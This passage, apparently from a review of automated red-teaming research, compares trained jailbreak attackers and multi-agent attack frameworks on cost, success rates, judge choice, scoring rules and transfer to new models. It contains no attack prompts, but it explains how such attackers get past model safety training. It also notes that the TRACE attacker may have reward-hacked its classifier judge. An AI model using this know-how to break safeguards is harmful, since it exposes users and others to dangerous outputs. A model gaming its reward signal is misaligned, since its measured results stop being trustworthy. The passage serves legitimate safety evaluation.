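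These tests also provide some of the evidence missing from He and colleagues' study, because they include two trained attackers, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1. Both send single messages, so each attempt is one target call. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random changes to the request with one attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. Jailbreak-R1, whose training rewards variety, reached almost 100%. Training can give an attacker an early lead, but the lead may not last if the attacker keeps trying the same thing.

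SABER assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, but a multi-agent framework with memory changes its approach after each failure. A tester could treat a whole run as one attempt, but would have to clear the memory between runs. The values of α and β also apply only to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests. SABER predicts what the judge will record, including any false successes.

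### What developers have reported spending

*SEMA* gives an unusually complete account of the resources used in training. Reinforcement learning ran for just under eight hours on eight H100 graphics processors, and the earlier fine-tuning took about ten minutes. Scoring the target's replies used 64.8 million tokens from a commercial model and cost $19.17.

The paper does not price the processors. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, gives Amazon's September 2026 list price as $6.88 per H100 per hour. At that price, SEMA's roughly 65 processor-hours would cost about $444, bringing the total to about $460. This covers one successful run, but not the researchers' time or the failed experiments that usually come first.

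Running times are harder to compare. *SEMA* reports that its attacker handled 159 requests in 25 seconds, while X-Teaming took 2 hours and 13 minutes. But SEMA's time apparently covered only writing the messages, before any target had replied. X-Teaming also ran on different hardware and handled the requests one at a time.

In the later SEMA-Auto study, Feng and colleagues ran the attackers against the same copy of GPT-OSS-120B in batches of 100 requests and included the target's replies.

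| Attacker | Average turns | Time for 159 requests | Calls to commercial models per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 3.5 | 31 minutes | None |
| X-Teaming | 5.7 | 38 minutes | About 7 to 32 |
| TRACE, another trained attacker | 6.5 | 1.2 hours | None |
| SEMA | 6.0 | 1.8 hours | None |

With matched budgets, SEMA lost its original 300-fold advantage, and X-Teaming finished in about a third of SEMA's time. SEMA-Auto was the fastest of the four, largely because it stops once it rates an attack as successful. Training did not make the attackers consistently faster, but it removed the cost of using commercial models. The trained attackers still need their own processors, and none of these times include training.

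A single prompted attacker can be very cheap. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates that five rounds against GPT-4o cost $0.0185 per request. Almost all of this pays for the target's replies, and the attacker's share is well under a tenth of a cent. The estimate covers all five rounds whether or not they succeed, although the paper describes it as the cost of a successful jailbreak.

Developing an attack can have an up-front cost even without training. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 on AutoRISE's two runs, about a quarter of the estimated cost of training SEMA.

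### When training pays for itself

Training is a fixed cost, so it pays only if the attacker then saves enough on each request:

break-even number of requests = training cost ÷ (framework's cost per request − trained attacker's cost per request)

Suppose training a single attacker costs $2,000 and each request then costs $0.05, while a multi-agent framework needs no training but costs $0.45 per request. The trained attacker saves $0.40 per request, so it breaks even after 5,000 requests, when either design has cost $2,250. After 1,000 requests, the framework is cheaper, at $450 against $2,050. After 20,000, the trained attacker has cost $3,000 and the framework $9,000.

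The estimate for SEMA can replace the $2,000 figure, but the running costs are still assumptions because the studies do not report comparable dollar figures for both designs. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the comparison.

| Training cost | Trained attacker, per request | Framework, per request | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (illustrative) | $0.05 | $0.45 | 5,000 requests |
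| $460 (estimate for SEMA) | $0.05 | $0.45 | 1,150 requests |
| $460 (estimate for SEMA) | $0.05 | $0.10 | 9,200 requests |

A developer who tests every new model version on thousands of requests could reach any of these numbers, but someone running HarmBench's 159 requests once would reach none of them.

Training an attacker is hard to justify on cost alone when a prompted one is cheap. Even if the trained attacker cost nothing to run, it would save $0.0185 per request and take about 25,000 requests to recover the $460 spent on training. To be worth the money, it would have to find more weaknesses or find them with fewer target calls.

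The formula also assumes that both attackers find equally useful weaknesses. If one succeeds twice as often, cost per success is a fairer measure than cost per request, though it can still overrate a trained attacker whose attacks have become less varied.

The calculation changes again if each new target needs its own training run, as the most resistant models did in the SEMA-Auto study. Suppose a tester has four targets and 2,000 requests for each. With the illustrative figures, the totals are:

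- **One trained attacker that works on all four targets:** $2,400.
- **A framework:** $3,600, if it needs no new development for each target.
- **A trained attacker with a separate run for each target:** $8,400.

If each target needs its own training run, adding more targets does not help recover the cost of training, because each target has to reach 5,000 requests on its own. At 2,000 requests per target, the trained attacker saves $800 on each, so training is worthwhile only if each run costs less than $800.

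A $460 run would qualify, but that price applies only when the tester can run the target privately. Training against a commercial model also requires paying for its replies. *The Trojan Example* estimates that each GPT-4o reply costs $0.00358, so 245,000 replies would add about $880 and bring the total to roughly $1,340. Long conversations would probably cost more, since the target has to process the earlier turns again for each reply.

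A training run can also fail, wasting the money spent on it. When Feng and colleagues trained TRACE directly against GPT-6 Astra, the resulting attacker succeeded on about 4% of requests. If half of all training runs failed to produce a usable attacker, the expected cost of getting one would double, and so would the number of requests needed to break even.

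## Experiments that run both designs on the same models

The most direct comparison of the two designs is the SEMA-Auto study, which researchers from Microsoft and the University of Rochester published in October 2026. Feng and colleagues ran their new attacker and 12 existing attacks on the same five targets and scored them all with the same judges. The existing attacks include other fine-tuned attackers, prompted single attackers such as Crescendo and GOAT, and the X-Teaming framework.

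### An attacker that learns when to stop

After each reply from the target, SEMA-Auto decides whether to stop or write another message, whereas in X-Teaming a separate evaluator decides.

Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model when to stop and when to continue. Within one or two training updates, it began making the same choice every time, regardless of the target's reply. Some runs always stopped after the first message, and others always continued to the turn limit. Feng and colleagues call this decision collapse. Of two runs that differed only in random seed, one always stopped and the other always continued.

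The untrained model was already bad at recognising success. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that complied but added a disclaimer. Reordering the two options in its instructions changed its stopping rate from 3.9% to 44%. Training then made this worse, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only choices that the model still makes. A reward for stopping at the right time has no effect once the model never stops.

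Feng and colleagues therefore taught the choice separately from the attack, by showing the model the correct choice after each reply. On a test where guessing would score 50%, the model's accuracy was 59.7% when reinforcement learning included none of this teaching and 92.1% when it included the most. They later found reports of similar collapses in models that learn when to reason at length or when to stop searching for information.

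SEMA-Auto still depended on a judge in training, where a score from GPT-4.1 determined which choices counted as correct.

### Some trained attackers lost to the framework

Two of the other trained attackers also read the target's replies. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its attacker for a harmful final reply, with extra credit during the conversation for avoiding refusals and keeping the replies relevant to the request. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026; a separate study from the budget comparison in *Fair ASR*) introduced TRACE, which tries to identify which turns deserve the credit.

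The table gives average success rates on AdvBench with one attempt per request. GPT-4o-mini judged only the target's last reply. SEMA-Auto, SEMA, TRACE and TROJail were all trained against Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five targets.

| Attacker | Design | Attacking model | AdvBench requests used in training | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 82.6% |
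| SEMA | Fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 74.5% |
| TRACE | Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B | All | 53.5% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-agent | GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, with GPT-4o as evaluator | None | 50.0% |
| Crescendo | Prompted single | GPT-4o | None | 31.5% |
| TROJail | Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-3B | All | 21.3% |
| GOAT | Prompted single | GPT-4o-mini | None | 16.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Fine-tuned, one message | Qwen2.5-7B | Not stated | 14.3% |

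A trained attacker does not always beat a framework. SEMA-Auto and SEMA beat X-Teaming easily, but TRACE was less than four points ahead, and TROJail and Jailbreak-R1 were far behind. TROJail's average is low partly because it did much worse on some targets it had not trained against. But even on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 33.7% of requests, compared with 46.5% for X-Teaming.

X-Teaming could also try far fewer attacks per request than in its developers' tests. It succeeded on 52.8% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o with a single attempt of up to seven turns, compared with 94.3% when it had ten plans per request.

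The choice of judge can change which design scores higher. The next table shows averages over the same five targets on HarmBench. SEMA-Auto, SEMA, TRACE and TROJail had not trained on HarmBench requests. Qwen3 Guard, the third judge, is a safety filter and was generally the most lenient.

| Attacker | GPT-4o-mini | HarmBench classifier | Qwen3 Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 54.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
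| SEMA | 43.9% | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| TRACE | 37.0% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| X-Teaming | 36.2% | 52.2% | 72.6% |
| Crescendo | 24.0% | 42.8% | 76.6% |
| TROJail | 18.9% | 40.4% | 42.1% |

TRACE leads X-Teaming by almost 16 points under the HarmBench classifier, but that classifier also supplied TRACE's training reward and determined when it stopped. Under GPT-4o-mini the two are almost level, and under Qwen3 Guard X-Teaming is ahead. SEMA-Auto comes first under all three judges, so its lead over X-Teaming does not depend on which one is used.

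### The last reply or any reply

Both tables above use the last-turn rule, which counts only the target's final reply. Under the any-turn rule, a harmful reply at any point counts as a success, even if the target refuses later.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison. Against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, GOAT, a prompted single attacker, succeeded on 5.0% of requests by the last-turn rule, while X-Teaming, a multi-agent framework, succeeded on 50.3%. By the any-turn rule, GOAT was ahead, with 66.7% to X-Teaming's 62.6%.

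The same pattern appears in the averages over all five targets, shown in the next table as scored by the HarmBench classifier. The last column estimates how many target replies each success takes by dividing the average number of turns by the last-turn success rate.

| Attacker | Last turn | Any turn | Average turns | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 82.2% | 88.8% | 3.7 | 4.5 |
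| TRACE | 67.9% | 72.1% | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| SEMA | 67.4% | 83.8% | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| X-Teaming | 52.2% | 60.1% | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Crescendo | 42.8% | 47.9% | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| TROJail | 40.4% | 43.5% | 7.1 | 17.7 |
| GOAT | 17.6% | 63.0% | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 1.0 | 5.8 |

GOAT has no evaluator and always uses all ten turns, so it often continues after a success and ends on a failure. X-Teaming's evaluator usually stops the conversation in time, and most of X-Teaming's advantage over GOAT seems to come from stopping at the right time. A tester who can read the whole conversation afterwards could get much of the same benefit by running a judge over the replies in GOAT's conversations, although GOAT would still need almost three times as many turns as X-Teaming.

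The any-turn rule gives longer conversations more chances to count as successes, so it also favors SEMA, which always sends its full seven-message plan. Among SEMA's HarmBench conversations that had succeeded at some point, 20.3% ended on a reply that the same judge rejected. The figure was 11.8% for X-Teaming, 7.8% for SEMA-Auto and 6.1% for TRACE. On Llama 3.1 8B, SEMA overtakes SEMA-Auto under the any-turn rule, by 92.5% to 88.1%. But when Feng and colleagues looked only at the first three turns, SEMA-Auto averaged 86.2% over the five targets and SEMA 75.3%.

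Feng and colleagues prefer the last-turn rule because it treats a conversation as one attempt, like a single message from a one-turn attacker. They argue that an any-turn result over ten turns should be compared with a one-turn attacker's success rate over ten attempts. They also accept that a later refusal does not undo a harmful reply, and they report both measures.

The any-turn rule is better for finding out whether a target ever complied, provided the judge is accurate. Each extra reply scored is another chance for the judge to record a false success, so GOAT's 63.0% is probably more inflated than X-Teaming's 60.1%. The last-turn rule also tests whether the attacker can recognise success, which matters less to a developer who will review every conversation anyway.

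Jailbreak-R1 moves from last place to second when the methods are ranked by target replies per success. It fails on most requests, but each failure uses only one target reply. Repeating it might still not cover every request, since its successes may fall mostly on the easy ones. X-Teaming and TRACE need almost the same number of target replies per success, despite the gap between their success rates, but X-Teaming makes many more calls to commercial models.

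### Evaluators that change their minds

An in-loop evaluator can end an attack too early if it accepts a reply by chance. To measure this, Feng and colleagues collected replies that the evaluator had judged successful, ending the attack, and had the same evaluator judge each one again. X-Teaming's evaluator repeated its verdict 92.0% of the time and Crescendo's 82.8%.

Both evaluators use GPT-4o with a setting meant to make its output as consistent as possible. Most of Crescendo's reversals were large drops in score. The evaluator first gave each of these replies at least 80 out of 100, but the second time it gave 71.0% of them a 0.

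The test covers only accepted replies, so it does not show how often an evaluator misses a success. An evaluator can also repeat a wrong verdict. Disagreement between judges was a bigger problem than one judge's inconsistency, since GPT-4o-mini rejected more than a third of the successes at which TRACE had stopped and almost half of TROJail's. A framework could catch many of the chance verdicts by running its evaluator twice before stopping, but this would not help if the evaluator's standard were wrong.

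### TRACE against frameworks that use GPT-4o

TRACE assigns credit more directly than earlier trained attackers. After a successful attack, it removes one earlier exchange from the conversation and has the target answer the final message again. If the new reply is harmless, the removed exchange probably mattered and receives more credit. In one set of successful conversations, 47.1% of the earlier exchanges mattered by this test. He and colleagues treat the result as an approximation, since a conversation with a missing exchange may no longer make sense.

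The experiments tested TRACE on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) using three sets of requests. Each attack had one attempt of up to five turns. GPT-4o wrote X-Teaming's plans and Qwen2.5-32B wrote its messages, while TRACE used a model with only 3 billion parameters.

Under the HarmBench classifier, X-Teaming's attack success rate averaged 38.4% and TROJail's 70.0%. TRACE reached 85.0% with a separate attacker for each target, and 87.1% with one attacker trained against two of the three targets. With GPT-4o as the judge, the separate TRACE attackers averaged 80.7% and X-Teaming 36.7%, so TRACE's lead over X-Teaming was not only due to training with the HarmBench classifier.

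The TRACE study also shows how much of this came from training. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model, prompted to attack alone, averaged 29.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised that to 72.4%, and TRACE's additions to 85.0%. With its larger models and extra roles, X-Teaming averaged only about nine points higher than the small untrained model.

The two studies overlap most closely on HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. In both, TRACE and TROJail had trained against that model. All figures below use the HarmBench classifier.

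| Attacker | SEMA-Auto study, last turn | SEMA-Auto study, any turn | TRACE study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 77.4% | 86.8% | 79.7% |
| TROJail | 61.6% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| X-Teaming | 50.3% | 62.6% | 38.4% |
| Crescendo | 48.4% | 56.6% | 22.6% |

The four attackers ranked in the same order in both studies, with the two trained attackers ahead of the framework. The results for X-Teaming and Crescendo vary much more between studies. One likely reason is that He and colleagues gave every multi-turn attack five turns, while Feng and colleagues allowed X-Teaming seven and Crescendo ten. TROJail was trained with a five-turn limit, so the shorter limit suited it better than it suited Crescendo.

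TROJail's overall average is more than 30 points above X-Teaming's in the TRACE study but almost 29 points below it on AdvBench in the SEMA-Auto study. He and colleagues appear to have trained a new TROJail attacker for each target, whereas Feng and colleagues tested one attacker on five targets. Training the attacker against its target can therefore matter more than the choice between the two designs.

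### What could have tilted the results

In every study here, the authors' own attacker ranks first. Xiong and colleagues tested theirs, TROJail, on four small open models, training a separate attacker against each target and counting the best of three attempts. TROJail's success rate averaged 86.2%, compared with 73.1% for X-Teaming and 51.5% for Jailbreak-R1. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without TROJail's extra rewards, reached 81.4%, but in the TRACE study it came out slightly ahead of TROJail.

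Nothing suggests that the later studies ran TROJail badly. On HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Xiong and colleagues reported 84.5% with three attempts, and He and colleagues measured 83.7%. Siren's results are harder to reconcile. It trailed X-Teaming by 26 points in the TROJail study and led it by 26 in the TRACE study. The two studies used different targets and numbers of attempts, but against Llama 3.1 8B, Siren did much better with one attempt in the TRACE study (60.8%) than with three in the TROJail study (37.0%). The two groups may have used different versions of the attacker or different settings. A single published figure for a rival method is therefore weak evidence of how well that method works.

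The attacking models also differ in size. This cannot explain why X-Teaming scored lower than much smaller trained attackers, but it could have lowered TROJail's scores, because TROJail had 3 billion parameters while SEMA-Auto and TRACE had 7 billion. The effect is probably modest, since a 3-billion-parameter version of SEMA-Auto still averaged 74.7% on AdvBench.

Training on AdvBench may have increased the trained attackers' advantage. SEMA-Auto did almost as well on AdvBench requests left out of its training (82.1%) as on those it was trained on (82.7%), so it had not simply memorised the training requests. But requests from the same collection can resemble one another, so HarmBench is a better check.

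Feng and colleagues report that SEMA-Auto scored only 0.4 points lower on HarmBench than on AdvBench. But that figure compares scores from different judges, GPT-4o-mini on AdvBench and the HarmBench classifier on HarmBench. With GPT-4o-mini judging both, SEMA-Auto fell from 82.6% on AdvBench to 54.0% on HarmBench, and X-Teaming fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, which cut SEMA-Auto's lead from about 33 points to 18. Familiarity with AdvBench may explain part of SEMA-Auto's larger drop, although the relative drops were closer, at 35% and 28%.

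Results can also vary between training runs. He and colleagues put TRACE's lead over TROJail on the Llama HarmBench test at 20.6 points, plus or minus 6.3. That range accounts for variation across requests and repeated attacks, but not for what might change if the attackers were retrained. The runs that collapsed in opposite directions show that the random seed can have a large effect.

None of these studies separates the effect of training the attacker from the effect of dividing the work among agents. An experiment could do so by running X-Teaming with Qwen2.5-7B in all its roles and comparing it with SEMA-Auto and an untrained Qwen2.5-7B attacker.

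## Whether attacks and attackers transfer to new models

Developers release new models every few months, so an attacker that works on only one model soon becomes less useful. "Transfer" can refer to three different tests. A tester can take messages that worked on one model and send them unchanged to another. A tester can also run the attacker against a model it has never practised on, so that it writes new messages. Or the tester can change the goal to a kind of harm that the attacker did not practise.

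An attacker can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, an attacker that adapts closely to each model may succeed on many new models even though the messages it writes for one rarely work on others.

### Saved attacks sent to another model

Saved attacks can be reused without calling the attacker again. In *JPRO*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested how well they transfer between four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. JPRO is a multi-agent framework with a planner, an attacker, a modifier that corrects the images, and a verifier. The researchers attacked each model with the 2,000 questions in RedTeam-2K, kept the most effective pairs of image and message, and sent them to the other three models. The last row of the table shows how often JPRO succeeded when it attacked each model directly.

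| Attacks developed on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 45.80% | 50.25% | 53.20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.75% | – | 52.90% | 51.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.25% | 39.60% | – | 62.80% |
| InternVL2.5 | 41.70% | 41.35% | 47.50% | – |
| The same model (direct attack) | 60.95% | 65.45% | 75.50% | 73.20% |

On average, saved attacks from the other models succeeded 65% to 76% as often as a direct attack. That is a good result, since a direct attack can try five plans of up to seven turns each. The success rates are all multiples of 0.05%, so they appear to be calculated over all 2,000 questions, including those on which the original attack failed.

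Zhou and colleagues conclude that attacks developed on better-defended models transfer better. The average transfer success rate falls from 49.75% for attacks developed on GPT-4o to 43.52% for those developed on InternVL2.5. But each average excludes the model the attacks were developed on, so the GPT-4o average covers three easier targets, while the InternVL2.5 average includes the two hardest. Attacks developed on GPT-4o and tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the reverse, beat attacks from the open models on the same target by only two to six percentage points. The attacks that worked best on InternVL2.5 were developed on Qwen2.5-VL, the easiest model to attack directly.

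Wallace and colleagues ran a similar replay with an early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker. It practised against nine frozen models, and the researchers then tried the attacks it found against each model on the other eight. Attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

Attacks that fail to transfer can be a good sign. If the attacker finds an attack that works on each of the nine models, and those attacks fail on the other models, it has probably adapted to each model's particular weaknesses. An attacker that had lost diversity would send all nine much the same attack. In earlier runs with only one opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several models with different weaknesses encouraged a wider search.

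A replay can also fail because the second model is harder to attack, so failure alone does not prove that the attacker tailored its attacks to the first model. Suppose attacks found on model A work 80% of the time on A and 20% on B. If attacks found on B work 80% of the time on B and 20% on A, neither model is harder to attack overall, and the attacker has tailored its attacks. If attacks found on B instead work 90% of the time on A, B is probably just better defended.

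Replays can also fail by chance, because a model's replies vary from one call to the next and some past successes were lucky. When Gautam and colleagues sent AutoRISE's saved prompts again to the models used to develop them, only about 29% of the earlier successes recurred on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. A 29% success rate on a second model may therefore be no lower than a rerun on the original model would give. A replay test needs that rerun as its baseline, and JPRO's table doesn't include one.

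Transfer also depends on whether the attacks move to an older or a newer model. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other OpenAI models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Testers usually want to reuse attacks from an old model on a new one, whose developer may have trained it on those attacks. In that case, saved attacks are useful for checking that old weaknesses are gone, but a low success rate reveals little about new ones.

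### AutoRISE's 17-point gain

AutoRISE's two sets of prompts also test how well saved attacks transfer, although AutoRISE is not a team of cooperating roles. Gautam and colleagues developed one set on four moderately defended models and the other on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They then sent both sets, and eight existing ones, to five models not used in development. The table includes JBDistill-Bench, the existing set with the highest average.

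| Model | AutoRISE, easier development targets | AutoRISE, harder development targets | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% | 23.0% |

Most of the 17-point gain (40.0% versus 23.0%) comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, which was one of the four development targets. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the gain falls to 8.5 points. On Kimi-K2.5, the AutoRISE set did slightly worse than JBDistill-Bench. On Grok 4, it did worse than WildJailbreak, another existing set, which succeeded 28.6% of the time.

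The prompts developed on harder targets succeeded less often on average, but they transferred more evenly and worked about twice as often on Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4. Neither set was very effective against GPT-5.2. Gautam and colleagues suggest that well-defended targets ruled out shortcuts specific to one family of models and pushed the agent towards weaknesses that many models share. This is plausible and fits the small advantage that JPRO's harder sources had, but there was only one run of each kind, and the run on harder targets lasted 150 cycles instead of 36.

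The sets also contain different kinds of prompts. AutoRISE's prompts had all succeeded at least once before the test, whereas AdvBench, another of the eight existing sets, consists of plain harmful requests with no attack added. JBDistill-Bench is a fairer comparison because it is also a selection of effective attacks.

### Trained attackers on unfamiliar models

Unlike a saved attack, which is fixed, an attacker can write something new for each target. Feng and colleagues tested four attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B on four models that were new to them. The table gives the AdvBench success rates for each target, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. X-Teaming had not been trained against any of the five targets.

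| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 77.5% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| SEMA | 79.0% | 79.6% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 54.8% |
| TRACE | 62.9% | 76.3% | 61.2% | 46.0% | 21.0% |
| TROJail | 33.7% | 50.4% | 13.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| X-Teaming | 46.5% | 51.3% | 60.6% | 47.7% | 43.8% |

X-Teaming's results give a rough idea of how hard each model is to attack. X-Teaming did about as well on GPT-4o as on Llama, while TROJail fell from 33.7% on Llama to 3.7% on GPT-4o. So GPT-4o is not a much harder target in general, and TROJail had probably learned to exploit weaknesses that GPT-4o does not share. TRACE's fall on DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks similar, since X-Teaming lost less than three points there.

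An attack's success rate can also drop on a new model for reasons other than the attacker's training. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that people designed by hand, succeeded on 35.2% of requests to Llama and 1.2% of requests to GPT-4o. Any attack that relies on one kind of weakness can fail on a model without that weakness.

Poor transfer also makes conversations longer, because the attacker keeps trying. TROJail averaged 6.3 turns on Llama and 9.5 on GPT-4o, close to its limit of ten. SEMA-Auto's average fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.6.

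It is not clear why SEMA-Auto and SEMA transfer better. One possible reason is that they learned from scores given by GPT-4.1 models, while TRACE and TROJail learned from the HarmBench classifier, but the study did not test the effect of this difference separately. Reading the target's replies cannot fully explain the result, because TRACE and TROJail read them and SEMA does not. The attacker's size cannot fully explain it either, since even the 3-billion-parameter SEMA-Auto succeeded on 78.1% of requests to GPT-4o.

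The choice of practice targets probably matters too. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against targets that did not learn to resist, the attackers did better against the model they had practised on, but they did worse against unfamiliar models and were more prone to diversity loss.

### Hardened targets and counter-training

The four trained attackers mostly failed against models with stronger safety training. Feng and colleagues tested them, along with Jailbreak-R1, on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. No attacker's success rate exceeded 19.5% on any of these models, with either of two judges and either of two sets of requests.

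They then counter-trained SEMA-Auto, SEMA and TRACE, with a separate attacker for each model. They did the same for GPT-6 Astra, but the paper gives no results for it without counter-training. The table again shows AdvBench results judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Attacker | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama | 11.9% | 4.6% | 1.7% | Not reported |
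| SEMA, trained on Llama | 8.5% | 9.0% | 2.1% | Not reported |
| TRACE, trained on Llama | 5.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | Not reported |
| X-Teaming | 11.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Crescendo | 23.8% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| SEMA-Auto, counter-trained | 68.5% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| SEMA, counter-trained | 54.6% | 70.6% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| TRACE, counter-trained | 11.0% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 4.2% |

Before counter-training, neither design had a useful advantage. SEMA-Auto averaged 6.1% over the first three models and X-Teaming 4.6%, so SEMA-Auto's large lead on easier models had almost disappeared. Crescendo, a prompted single attacker, did better than both, at 13.6%.

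Counter-training raised SEMA-Auto and SEMA to between 55% and 77%. The two score almost the same on GPT-6 Astra, so practice against the target seems to matter more there than SEMA-Auto's ability to read replies and decide when to stop.

TRACE gained much less, at least according to GPT-4o-mini, which counted 8.1% of its AdvBench attacks on GPT-5.4 as successes. The HarmBench classifier, which supplied TRACE's training reward, counted 71.3%. For SEMA-Auto on the same model, GPT-4o-mini counted 76.9% and the HarmBench classifier 75.8%. TRACE may have learned mainly to draw replies that the HarmBench classifier accepts, which would be reward hacking. Human labels on the disputed replies could settle whether it did.

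SEMA-Auto scored 61.0% against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 5.2% for X-Teaming, but SEMA-Auto had far more access to the model. On the study's standard schedule, its reinforcement learning involves about 34,000 practice conversations with the target, or roughly 65 for every request in AdvBench. X-Teaming had one conversation per request and no practice.

AdvBench also favours SEMA-Auto, which was trained on most of the benchmark's requests. SEMA-Auto leads X-Teaming by about 56 points on AdvBench but by only 14.5 on HarmBench, where the same judge scored them at 18.9% and 4.4%. X-Teaming also ran on models much older than GPT-6 Astra.

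The comparison is a fair measure of what someone with heavy access to a model can achieve, but not of transfer, because the counter-trained attacker never had to transfer to a new model. The results on the other three hardened models before counter-training are a better test of transfer, and the two designs perform similarly on them.

Extra attempts alone would probably not let X-Teaming match SEMA-Auto, which succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 56.0% of HarmBench requests with ten attempts per request. If X-Teaming's average chance of success is 4.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed on at most 1 − (1 − 0.044)^10, or about 36%, of requests, and on fewer if some requests are harder than others. X-Teaming might do better if it could learn from thousands of practice conversations, as Mastermind does with its store of strategies, but nobody has run that comparison.

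Few outsiders could hold that many practice conversations with a commercial model before losing access, but a developer can with its own model. Feng and colleagues tested each counter-trained attacker only on its own target, so their results do not show whether a developer would have to repeat the training for every new model.

### Goals the attacker has not practised

HarmBench contains requests that are new to attackers trained on AdvBench, but many of them involve similar kinds of harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an April 2026 paper from NVIDIA, tested a bigger difference between training and test goals. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive language, such as insults, threats and profanity, then tested it on goals that mostly involve code, such as getting a model to write malware or to import software packages that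 do not exist.

The attacker receives each goal as a short description in ordinary language. A larger model turns the description into many specific tasks. For training, it also writes a rubric that a judge uses to score the replies. A tester can therefore add a goal without first building a detector for it.

Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals it had practised. On new goals, the rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, a gain of about 8.5 points compared with 51 on the practised goals.

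The fall from 85% to 29.35% overstates the loss, because the judge changed along with the goals. A language model judged replies for the goals the attacker had practised on, while pattern-matching programs judged replies for the new ones. When the researchers read some of the replies marked as failures, they found that the malware detector had missed code in languages it did not cover. The detector could also wrongly count as a success a reply that refused the request but included some related code.

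For some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero. The larger model had changed the goal so much while preparing the tasks that the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the detector checked for. These zeros lower the averages but don't measure the attacker's skill. A prompted framework could fail in the same way if its planner misread the goal.

The attacker may also have specialised too much. Longer training kept improving results on the practised goals, but on some new goals the success rate peaked earlier. The researchers chose their best version by its results on practised goals, but another version, trained against a different target, did better on the new ones, with a success rate of 37.8%. A developer who wants an attacker for unforeseen goals should therefore set aside some goals for choosing between versions and others for the final test.

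Rewarding the attacker for variety gave mixed results. In one setup it raised success on new goals and made the attacks more varied, but in another the training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on goals it had trained on. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

A framework should adapt to a new goal more easily than a trained attacker, because it has not been trained for a particular goal. None of these studies tested both on goals as unfamiliar as NVIDIA's, so they do not measure how large this advantage is.

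### Swapping in a stronger model

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the attacker and its target. If attacks become harder as the target's ability grows relative to the attacker's, every attacker will eventually become outdated. A multi-agent framework should then be easier to update than a fine-tuned attacker, because its operator can put a newer model in each role without any training.

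These experiments show that the capability gap between attacker and target does not decide the result by itself, though none of them varied the gap while holding the target's safety training constant. A counter-trained attacker with 7 billion parameters succeeded on most AdvBench requests to GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. X-Teaming did worse against Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller commercial models in the study, than against GPT-6 Astra. How well a developer has trained a model to resist attacks can therefore matter more than how capable the model is.

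A stronger attacker does help on ordinary targets. Feng and colleagues built SEMA-Auto on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their average attack success rates on HarmBench across the five standard targets were 40.1%, 54.0% and 62.5%. The 3-billion-parameter model came from a different family, so size may not explain all of the gain from 3 to 7 billion. With the HarmBench classifier as the judge, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions were almost equal, at 82.2% and 82.5%.

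Zhou and colleagues tested JPRO on HarmBench with three different models as its planner and attacker, the kind of swap that a framework's operator would make. The averages below cover the targets Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5.

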